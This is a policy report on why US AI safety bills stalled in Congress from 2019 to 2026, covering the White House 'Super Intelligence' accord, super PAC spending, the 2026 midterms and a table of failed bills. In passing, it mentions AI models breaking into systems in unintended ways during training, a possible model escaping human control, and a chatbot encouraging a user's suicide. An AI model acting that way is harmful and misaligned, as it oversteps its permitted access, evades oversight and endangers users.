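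This was a much easier request than anything members asked for in September 2026. The office would test models only with the developers' consent, and the developers wanted the office. Bills to authorize it had been through committee in both chambers. But Republicans won the White House and both chambers in November, so they no longer needed to settle with a Democratic Senate. The defense bill that President Joe Biden signed on 23 December did not authorize the office.

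Other AI measures came closer to passing. On 17 December, three days before government funding was due to run out, leaders of both parties published a stopgap bill of more than 1,500 pages. It included limits on American investment in Chinese AI and the Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. Elon Musk and Trump attacked the bill the next day, and Speaker Mike Johnson withdrew it. The version that passed was about 120 pages and had neither measure.

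Both measures lost their place in a must-pass bill but kept their supporters, and they became law within a year, the first as a separate bill in May 2025 and the second in that December's defense law. The proposal to authorize the testing office fared worse because the new administration renamed the office and saw its purpose differently. A delay of a few weeks can therefore do no harm or end a proposal's chances, depending on what the election changed.

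### The lame-duck session of 2026

The schedule allowed a useful amount of time after the 2026 election. The House was due back on 9 November, eight weeks before the Congress ended on 3 January. Excluding Thanksgiving week, the last two weeks of the year and Veterans Day, that left 24 weekdays. By the morning of 9 December, only eight of them remained.

A contested bill takes at least nine days in the Senate if opponents use every delay. If Thune had started one on Wednesday 9 December and kept the Senate in session through the nights and the weekend, it could have passed on Thursday the 17th. The House would then have had to accept it the next day. Thune would also have needed the same floor time for the defense bill.

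The president has ten days to consider a bill, which shortens the session further. If Congress sent Trump a bill on Monday 21 December, he could wait until New Year's Day to veto it, and members would have two days to return and override him. If the bill arrived much later, he could leave it unsigned and it would die when the Congress ended. In 2020, members could override his veto of the defense bill only because they had passed it by 11 December.

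Members who are retiring or have lost their seats no longer need donors or their party's voters, so they can as easily vote against AI rules as for them. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, had announced two days earlier that he would not run again. Still, departing members are supposed to be the main advantage of a lame-duck session, because a Republican who privately wanted AI rules could vote for them. This would have mattered most for a bill that needed 13 Republican senators.

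Departing members also have no more power over the schedule than before, and some will soon be looking for work as lobbyists, which gives them a new reason to please the industry.

Cruz had a strong reason to hold his postponed markup, because he would lose his chairmanship in January, but Democrats had much less reason to help him. They would have had to let the bill override state laws in return for a standard they considered weak, weeks before they could start writing the bill themselves. Republicans had reasoned the same way in 2024.

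A new majority would let Democrats schedule hearings and votes, but they would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature to pass a law. Waiting for that majority could also mean a long delay, because the Armed Services committees normally write the next defense bill in the spring and summer, and Congress finishes it in December. An AI safety provision that missed the 2026 bill might have to wait until the end of 2027, unless leaders found room in a funding bill sooner.

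## The president's opposition and the reasons to wait

Any AI safety bill Congress passed in the autumn of 2026 would have gone to a president who called the danger a hoax. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. With every Democrat in favor, an override would have needed about 75 House Republicans and 20 Republican senators.

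No bill had shown close to that much Republican support. The FRONTIER Act started with three Republican sponsors, the AI Kill Switch Act had one Republican lead sponsor, and all 107 signers of the letter to Mike Johnson were Democrats. Members often vote for bills they haven't sponsored, so the possible support is larger than these numbers, but probably not by 70 Republicans.

Even unanimous support can disappear after a veto. In December 2025 Donald Trump vetoed two minor bills, one about a water pipeline in Colorado and one about land for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both had passed the House and Senate without a recorded vote against them. When the House tried to override the vetoes in January, most Republicans sided with the president and both attempts failed. Since most House Republicans wouldn't defy Trump even over minor bills, a Senate leader had little reason to spend two weeks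 of floor time on an AI bill that Trump was likely to veto.

### What Trump wanted

Trump's opposition was public and consistent. Besides calling the warnings a "hoax", he called them a "sick conspiracy", Roll Call reported in mid-September. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he considered bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He described AI as a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no "second place". The two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played this down, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

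None of these statements included a threat to veto a particular bill, and Trump did want Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws. After Congress twice declined to do so in 2025, he signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

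An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump's order also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. California later enacted two more AI safety laws, in September 2026.

This left some room for a bargain, since Trump needed Congress for the override and Democrats would want safety duties in return. But in June he had signed another order rejecting mandatory licensing and advance approval of models, which ruled out some of the duties Democrats most wanted.

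The administration's framework for testing frontier models was still secret in early October, so members could not tell whether a testing law would add much to what officials already did, and no one could publicly hold a company to the framework. Even Republicans worried about AI tended to turn to the administration first. In late September, for example, Senator Todd Young asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers, according to Gold.

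### The accord of 29 September

Trump's alternative to a law was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that he signed with six executives. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is part of SpaceX. (The unusual title reflects another order Trump signed that day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.)

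Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out what companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to do:

1. Monitor each model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemicals, and make sure models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
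3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the company's board responsibility for overseeing all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The first commitment addresses the summer's incidents better than several of the bills did, because it covers training as well as release.

But the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

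Under the reported terms, the auditors report to the company's own board, not to the government or the public. A board could learn that the company's controls had failed and not disclose it. The reported terms also set no penalty for breaking the agreement and do not define who counts as an independent auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

The nearest thing to enforcement is an older law that lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission sometimes treats a broken public promise as deception. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise as general as "robust internal controls," and the commission's current leaders answer to the president who wanted self-policing.

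### A substitute for a law or a first draft

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures, which supports the view that its main effect was political. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord gave any member of Congress who opposed a law something to cite, and it came on the same day that Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety bill.

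The White House agreement could also help a later law pass. Its signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and several Republicans had similar ideas. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's "hoax" description but wanted regulation to start with the industry, which could work out its own rules and the consequences for breaking them. "We could codify some of them," he told Roll Call. Outside audits had been a disputed part of the FRONTIER Act, and it is harder for a company to call them unworkable after its chief executive has agreed to them at the White House.

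A voluntary promise by AI companies has already become law, but only at the state level. In July 2023, seven companies promised President Joe Biden that they would test their models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing. The next year, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and in 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Congress passed nothing similar in the three years after the 2023 promises.

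The accord didn't end the pressure either. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers had not intended, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. The accord also can't explain why the Senate talks failed, because they had stalled before anyone signed it.

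### The case for waiting on the merits

Some of the arguments for delay had nothing to do with the election. A statute is hard to correct, because an amendment has to go through the same process as the original bill. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act had a loophole for laboratories without sales, which the sponsors closed in July. If Congress had rushed the June draft into law, the loophole might have lasted for years.

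The argument for waiting is stronger against some rules than others. Nobody yet knows the right test for whether a model might escape human control, so writing one into law would be a mistake. A duty to report serious incidents requires much less certainty, and it would produce the information lawmakers say they are waiting for. Congress can also give a law an expiration date or let a regulator update the technical details.

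Trump and Johnson relied more on the argument about competition with China. If American companies have to stop while Chinese ones continue, the United States could lose its lead and with it much of its influence over how the world uses AI. That is a serious objection to a unilateral pause such as the one Bernie Sanders wanted.

The China argument is much weaker against testing and audits. Six leading companies agreed to outside audits on the day Trump warned about coming second, so they evidently didn't expect audits to make them lose the race. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's pacing sometimes included "not training a model". A government that can block releases could still cause longer delays than a company would choose, so the China argument matters for how much power a regulator should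 have and how quickly it must decide.

### Why members put off a vote before an election

A recorded vote on AI would have divided Republicans by making them choose between the president and voters worried about AI. John Kennedy and Josh Hawley wanted safety laws, while Rand Paul objected even to a kill switch. Democrats were also divided, though less openly, between members who wanted to test new models and those who wanted to ban superintelligence. Leaders of both parties usually prefer to delay such votes until after an election.

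Each party may also have hesitated to give the other a success. A law signed in October would have helped Democrats such as Warner, who was seeking re-election on a record that included AI safety. It would also have let Republicans claim they had dealt with a problem Democrats were attacking them on. Politicians rarely admit to this kind of calculation, so the evidence that they made it in September is circumstantial.

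Democrats had a more obvious reason to wait, because they expected to gain seats and write a stronger bill. By the same logic, Republicans who wanted to override state laws should have hurried. In September, Cruz could still offer Democrats a duty of care in return for an override. The three main proposals that followed the election would all leave stronger state laws in place. Republicans who wanted no new duties risked less by waiting, since Trump would have his veto whatever the result in November.

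An election can also speed up legislation by making inaction politically risky. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Johnson made time in the House's last week for a bill on data centers and electricity prices, and Trump held his White House meeting five weeks before the election.

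But these examples suggest that election pressure produces whatever response is easiest for the people in charge. Members wanted to vote on electricity costs because voters can see them on their bills. Few voters could judge whether a frontier model had passed an adequate test, and politicians could show concern through a signed accord, a letter to the Speaker or a speech on the Senate floor without passing a law.

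### Money from the AI industry

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs funded by AI companies and their investors. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

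AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and wealthy donors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Some of that money went unspent, and some can't legally go to campaigns. Anthropic, for instance, barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from using its gifts for elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

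More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's count for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

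A member of Congress could conclude from that race that sponsoring an AI law might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, or that it might also attract more money in support. The voters still chose someone who favored safety rules. By September nearly all the primaries were over, and both networks then avoided close contests. By Sledge's calculation, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost.

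Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about winning elections, but donors also hope the threat of spending will keep members from acting. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. There is no direct evidence that fear of its spending stopped a bill in September, and Trump's opposition and the disputes over state law are enough to explain the outcome.

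### What voters thought

Most voters wanted the government to write new rules for AI and thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking its risks seriously enough, according to an October Reuters poll cited by AsiaOne.

But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that less than 0.5 percent of respondents to a New York Times and Siena poll named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The poll asked people to name one issue in their own words, so it missed anyone who cared about AI but cared more about prices. Still, a member who ignored AI safety in September risked losing very few votes over that alone.

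Data centers were different because they affected people where they lived. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A vote against a building that uses a lot of power is weak evidence of support for a federal regulator of AI models, though supporters of safety laws can cite the results as a sign of anger at the industry.

### The result, and bargaining in January

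Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They took at least 258 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and gained at least seven Senate seats, in Texas, Iowa, Ohio, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina and South Carolina (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). That gives them at least 54 senators if they lost none of their own seats. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought they might reach 56 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

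The table shows how many Republican votes an AI bill needs if every member votes and every Democrat supports it.

| Vote | Autumn 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House majority (218) | 3 | None |
| House veto override (290) | 75 | 32 |
| Senate vote to end debate (60) | 13 | 6, or 4 with 56 Democrats |
| Senate veto override (67) | 20 | 13, or 11 with 56 Democrats |

Getting a bill to the president will therefore be much easier, but overriding a veto will still require a sizable number of Republicans to vote against him. The Senate is also losing two Republicans who were unusually willing to break with their party, Susan Collins of Maine, who lost her seat, and Tillis, who is retiring.

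Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it. He reasoned that Trump hates losing and might turn on the advisers who had led the party to defeat, while AI companies would soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress. This is possible, but Trump showed little sign of changing his position that week. On 6 November he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Reuters judged that any AI legislation was unlikely to become law while he remained in office.

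Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. Representative Lori Trahan plans bills on independent testing and company liability. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a new independent agency, and Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, named electricity costs as one of his priorities. These goals would compete for the same floor time.

Democrats can start some of their work without Trump's signature. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) points out that committee control will give them subpoena power, and Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. The companies could decline the Democrats' October request for information, but they can't so easily ignore a subpoena. Democrats could also use hearings to prepare a bill for when the politics change. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment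 bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

The journalist Casey Newton was more cautious in a column summarized by Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). After the 2016 election, members of Congress spent years condemning social media companies but never passed meaningful regulation, even though Democrats held both chambers and the White House in 2021 and 2022. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

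## Federal AI bills that did not become law, 2019 to 2025

Members of Congress had been writing AI bills for years before September 2026, and most of the well-known ones failed. The table lists eleven proposals from 2019 to 2025, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate. By 2026, Congress had barely considered a frontier safety law and had not voted one down. Only one of the eleven proposals dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and its sponsors introduced it 15 days before that Congress ended.

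| Proposal and lead sponsors | Main duty | Furthest stage | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025: Wyden, Booker and Clarke (D) | Companies study how their automated decisions affect people | Sent to committee four times | No committee action |
| Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, 2023: Markey (D) | Platforms disclose how their algorithms work and don't discriminate | Sent to committee | No committee action |
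| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, 2023: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | None; lets people sue over AI output | Request to pass it, 13 December 2023 | Objection by Cruz |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, 2023: Klobuchar (D), Hawley (R) | Nobody distributes deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates | Committee approval, then a request to pass it, 31 July 2024 | Objection by Fischer |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act, 2024: Klobuchar (D), Murkowski (R) | Political ads made largely with AI carry a label | Committee approval, then a request to pass it, 31 July 2024 | Objection by Fischer |
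| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, 2024: Klobuchar (D), Collins (R) | A federal agency advises election offices on AI | Committee approval, May 2024 | No floor time |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, 2023: Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Platforms label AI content; companies certify or report on risky uses | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024 | No floor time |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024: Cantwell (D), Young (R) | None on companies; makes the government's AI testing office permanent | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024 | No floor time |
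| CREATE AI Act, 2023: Heinrich (D), Young (R) | None on companies; gives researchers computing power and data | Committee approval in both chambers, 2024 | No floor time |
| PREPARED for AI Act, 2024: Peters (D), Tillis (R) | Federal agencies assess the AI they buy | Senate calendar, 16 December 2024 | No floor time |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024: Romney (R), Reed (D) | Developers submit frontier models for government review | Sent to committee, 19 December 2024 | Expiry |

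### Bills that stayed in committee

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is the oldest of the eleven bills. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced it in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. It would make large companies study the effects of their automated systems and report to the Federal Trade Commission. Rep. Clarke's office (2023) gave housing, credit and education as examples of the decisions it would cover.

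No committee has voted on the Algorithmic Accountability Act in any of the four Congresses that received it, even in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the White House. In 2023, 12 Democratic senators backed the bill, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, and Maria Cantwell, also a Democrat, chaired the Commerce Committee. The 2025 version has eight Democratic backers in the Senate, according to Legisletter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. No Republican senator joined in either year. Committee chairs have limited time for markups, and a bill with support from only one party was unlikely to get 60 votes on the floor. Edward Markey's bill on online platforms, which had three Democratic sponsors, faced the same problem.

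The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act had support from both parties. Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and three other senators proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Romney and three others had published an outline in April 2024, but the senators did not introduce the bill until 19 December, when Romney was about to retire. No committee could have considered it over Christmas, so it was at most a starting point for later legislation.

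### The immunity bill, December 2023

On 14 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies. It would have stopped companies from using Section 230, the liability shield for websites, as a defense against claims based on generative AI (Sen. Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023)). The Commerce Committee took no action on it for six months.

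Hawley then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rumors of his plans had circulated for at least a week, according to Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, so opponents had time to organize. On 11 December, a coalition ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Americans for Prosperity sent Senate leaders a letter opposing the bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

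Two days later, Hawley made his request on the Senate floor. He said that a chatbot had encouraged a user to kill himself, and that the user had done so. He said the bill ended a special privilege and added no new regulation. Technology executives had already told the Judiciary Committee that Section 230 didn't cover their AI products, and he wanted to hold them to that.

Ted Cruz objected in an unusually friendly exchange (Congressional Record, 2023). He complained that the bill had not had a hearing or a markup, and compared it with a 2017 bill on websites that profited from sex trafficking, which gained 70 Senate cosponsors and passed with two votes against. He also feared that a flood of lawsuits would damage an industry competing with China. By his figures, American AI startups had raised $38 billion that year, more than 14 times as much as Chinese ones.

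Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once preferred lawsuits to regulation for controlling technology companies. Cruz said he still did, but in a "focused and targeted way", and offered to work with Hawley on the bill. The two do not seem to have produced a joint bill before Hawley's lapsed in January 2025. Cruz used much the same arguments against Mark Warner's safety board in September 2026.

The complaint about process was accurate, but neither Hawley nor Cruz could schedule a hearing in 2023 because both were in the minority. Cantwell could have scheduled one, but Blumenthal, a member of her party, either didn't ask her or didn't persuade her.

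The bill may also have mattered less than either senator suggested, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people say, and a chatbot produces its own text. Wyden, who co-wrote the law in 1996, has said it doesn't protect generative AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to go forward, under existing law, with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide.

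The critics' better argument was that the bill was too broad. Techdirt thought it would remove protection from any service that used AI, even in a dispute over something a user had written. A committee could probably have fixed that with a narrower definition, so on this point Cruz's demand for a markup was more than a delaying tactic.

### The elections bills, July 2024

Amy Klobuchar's elections bills had the committee process that Hawley's lacked. She chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which held a hearing on AI in elections and approved three bills on 15 May 2024. One told a federal agency to advise election offices. The other two affected campaigns directly:

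- The **Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act** would have banned materially deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates when someone distributed them to influence an election or raise money. Candidates could have sued. The bill exempted parody, satire and news reporting.
- The **AI Transparency in Elections Act** would have required a label on political ads made substantially with AI. Minor edits, such as cropping or changing colors, didn't count.

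At the May markup, Klobuchar said that the bills had bipartisan support "outside of this committee", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Hawley, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski sponsored them, but none of the three sat on the Rules Committee, and its senior Republican, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, opposed them.

On 31 July, 97 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the two campaign bills by unanimous consent. She called it a "hair-on-fire moment". Robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to stay home from the primary. She also pointed out that 18 states, including Texas, Florida and Mississippi, had passed similar laws.

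Fischer objected to both bills. She thought the ban was too broad and would reach political ads made with ordinary editing software, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024). She blocked the labeling bill because she thought it revived older Democratic bills on campaign advertising that had failed over free speech, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024). Klobuchar replied that Hawley was unlikely to have sponsored anything radical. She still hoped for a deal on labels in the fall, but the Senate never passed either bill.

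A court soon gave Fischer's worry some support. Elon Musk had just shared a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, which Klobuchar cited on the floor as a reason for labels. California passed its own law on election deepfakes that September. The man who made the Harris ad sued, and on 2 October a federal judge blocked most of the law on free speech grounds. Klobuchar's ban exempted parody, so it might have survived a similar challenge. The Supreme Court has also upheld disclosure rules for political ads several times, which makes the objection to the labeling bill harder to defend.

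Passing the bills that day might have had little effect on the 2024 election. The House had left for its August recess and was not due back until 9 September. By the time the House could have voted and Biden could have signed the bills, some states would have been sending out ballots, and platforms would have had weeks at most to prepare.

Some senators wanted less disclosure. On 31 July 2024, the Senate took a step toward placing on its calendar a bill to stop the Federal Communications Commission from requiring disclosure of AI in political ads (Congressional Record's *Measure Placed on the Calendar--S. 4853* (2024)). The bill did not become law.

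### The Thune and Klobuchar bill, November 2023 to January 2025

Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on 15 November 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists four senators from each party as sponsors.

The bill would have required large internet platforms to tell users when generative AI had created content. It would also have set up two levels of oversight for AI that makes important decisions. Companies using AI in "critical-impact" roles, such as running infrastructure, would have certified their own compliance with testing standards, while those using it in "high-impact" roles would only have had to publish reports.

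In a speech on 28 November, Thune praised the "light-touch approach" the United States had taken to the internet and called it a good model for AI. He criticized Biden's executive order on AI because the next president could easily reverse it, as Donald Trump later did. Thune also wanted the bill to go through the normal committee process, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

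The Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, the day Fischer blocked the elections bills. But a bill goes on the Senate calendar only after the committee formally reports it, and Cantwell, the chair, didn't do that until 18 December, 20 weeks later. Committees sometimes need time to write an explanatory report, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* shows that Commerce filed this bill without one. Cantwell reported her own Future of AI Innovation Act the same day (The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*), so she seems to have been clearing a backlog of bills.

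The bill was therefore available for a floor vote for 16 days, which included Christmas and a fight over government funding, before it expired on 3 January 2025.

Lack of floor time explains what happened in December, but not the following year. Thune became majority leader the day the bill died and could have scheduled a new version himself. He and Klobuchar didn't come close to introducing one until 2026, when, aides told Roll Call, they started from the old text. Republicans had also won the White House, and their main AI effort in Congress in 2025 was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

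Thune's earlier bill covered how companies use AI in risky settings, so it would not have applied to the incidents of July 2026, which involved models still being tested. The 2026 draft reportedly included a power to block the release of unsafe models, a large shift from the light regulation Thune had favored less than three years earlier.

### Schumer's forums and the 2024 roadmap

Several of these bills seem to have waited for Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader in 2023 wanted senators to learn about AI before they legislated. He held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December, with more than 150 experts taking part. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sundar Pichai all attended the first. Schumer said that everyone raised a hand when he asked the guests whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI.

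Schumer and his three partners published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They asked the committees to consider a long list of subjects and proposed $32 billion for research and development, but included no bill. GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI* called the roadmap "more of a spending plan than a vision for real regulation".

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected outside experts' reactions. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the research group AI Now, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that moved the debate into closed rooms dominated by industry. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, thought compromise had already weakened it at the outset as much as it usually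 weakens landmark bills by the end.

Many of these critics wanted civil rights protections more than rules for frontier models, so they objected to the roadmap's content as well as to how long it took. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted only three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was less critical and called it a small first step.

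Schumer argued in his defense that Congress would otherwise have watched "from the sidelines" while AI changed society, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He could also point to some results. In July 2024 he told the Senate that the elections bills reflected ideas from the roadmap (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and by then the Commerce Committee was approving AI bills several at a time.

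The timing supports the critics more. The roadmap came out in the 17th month of a 24-month Congress, with a summer recess and an election still to come. The Rules Committee approved Klobuchar's ban on deceptive fakes the same day, eight months after she introduced it. If the committee had acted in autumn 2023, she would have had most of a year to bargain with Fischer instead of 11 weeks.

Members also had plenty of ideas by the first forum. That month, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 (IDDP, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*, 2023). Hawley skipped the forum because he thought Congress should be legislating. He tried to pass legislation in December, but a single objection blocked it.

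Even if the Senate had moved much faster, the House would not have been ready. The House had no Speaker for three weeks of October 2023. Its leaders set up their own bipartisan AI task force in February 2024, and it published its report on 17 December, 17 days before the Congress ended. The Senate forums probably used up some months that could have gone to the narrow bills, but there is little sign that they prevented a broad AI law, because neither chamber had the votes for one.

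### Counting the failures

Five of the eleven proposals cleared a committee but never reached the floor. Three met an objection, two received no committee action, and one expired almost immediately after its sponsors introduced it.

These numbers depend on how the bills are counted and classified. Counting each version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act separately gives 14 bills, five of which got no committee action. The 2025 version is still formally pending until 3 January 2027. The table lists the immunity bill as stopped by an objection, but it had also gone six months without a hearing. Fischer's objections came five months before the Congress ended, so the elections bills ran out of floor time too.

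The sample isn't representative either. All eleven proposals were before the 118th Congress in some form, and the Brennan Center listed more than 150 AI bills in that Congress alone. The eleven are the ones that attracted attention, partly because they got further than most. Seven of them cleared a committee, while the typical bill never gets a markup, so the sample understates how many AI bills die in committee. All eleven also had their main sponsors in the Senate, so the sample leaves out most of what goes wrong in the House. And because it contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate what share of AI bills succeed.

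The more basic limit is that the count includes only the last obstacle each bill met. None of the eleven bills got a recorded floor vote, so nobody knows how many of them 60 senators supported.

Opposition from the technology industry, a popular explanation for why AI bills fail, probably does not explain every failure on this list. The CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act put no duty on companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the testing office made permanent, but both bills failed. Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed Klobuchar's ban on deceptive election fakes, which also failed. Industry opposition surely matters for stricter bills, but a bill can fail simply because no leader thinks it is worth several days of the Senate's time.

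### Why the Take It Down Act passed

One AI bill from the same period, the Take It Down Act, did become law. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

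Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July, at the same markup as the Thune and Klobuchar bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 3 December, two weeks before Cantwell reported the Thune and Klobuchar bill. After congressional leaders dropped the Take It Down Act from that month's funding bill, the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 February, and the House passed it under suspension of the rules on 28 April, by 409 to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May.

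Klobuchar was a lead sponsor of both bills and of the elections bills, so her skill as a legislator can't account for the difference. The kind of harm involved probably explains much of the difference. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them came to Washington and told members what had happened. One of them, Elliston Berry of Texas, had spent months trying to get the images taken off Snapchat. Members didn't need to be persuaded that the danger was real, and none wanted to defend the other side.

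The bill also avoided the disputes that stopped other AI bills. It placed duties on the people who post the images and on the websites that host them, but not on AI model developers. It used an existing regulator and had no clause overriding state laws. Meta, Google and Snap endorsed it.

Cruz's sponsorship also helped. He was the Commerce Committee's senior Republican in 2024 and its chair in 2025, and the senator most likely to object to a technology bill that had bypassed his committee. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill on Capitol Hill in March 2025, and President Trump promised to sign it in a speech to Congress the next day. That made it politically risky for Republicans to oppose the bill, which most Democrats already supported.

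The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also signed the letter against Hawley's immunity bill, warned that websites would delete lawful material to meet the 48-hour deadline, and that the bill had no penalty for false requests. Trump joked to Congress that he would use the law too. The foundation's free speech objections were much like Fischer's in 2024, but this time no senator blocked the bill over them. Courts give political speech the strongest protection, and every member of Congress has a personal interest in the rules for campaign ads, whereas few people defend sexual images made or shared without consent.

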